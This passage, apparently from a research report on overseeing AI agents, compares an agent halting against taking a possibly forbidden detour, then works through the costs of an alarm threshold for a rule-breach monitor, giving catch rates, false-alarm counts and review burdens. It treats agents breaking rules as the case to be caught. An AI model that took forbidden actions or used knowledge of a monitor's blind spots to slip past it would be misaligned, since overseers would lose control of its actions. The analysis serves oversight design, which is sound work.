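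Stopping on task C gives up the 2 points that the agent could have earned legally, so it makes sense only when the detour may be forbidden too and nobody is available to answer. Stopping can also do damage. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Taking the detour loses 5 points if X was allowed and none if X was forbidden. The agent needs to have a safe alternative ready, which is why Chou and colleagues' planner prepares contingency plans for states that may turn out to be unsafe.

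The same reasoning gives a threshold for the alarm. Gao suggests weighing the benefit of catching breaches against the burden of false alarms and the expense of running the monitor, but does not estimate these values. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and would break a rule on 10 of them. An alarm as accurate as the one for high-stakes inputs would catch 6.4 of the 10 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with about 500 false alarms. Reviewing every alarm would take about 79 reviews for each breach caught. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% would catch one more breach and add another 500 reviews. This looser threshold is worthwhile only if preventing a breach is worth more than about 500 reviews. If preventing one is worth fewer than 79 reviews, neither threshold is worthwhile.
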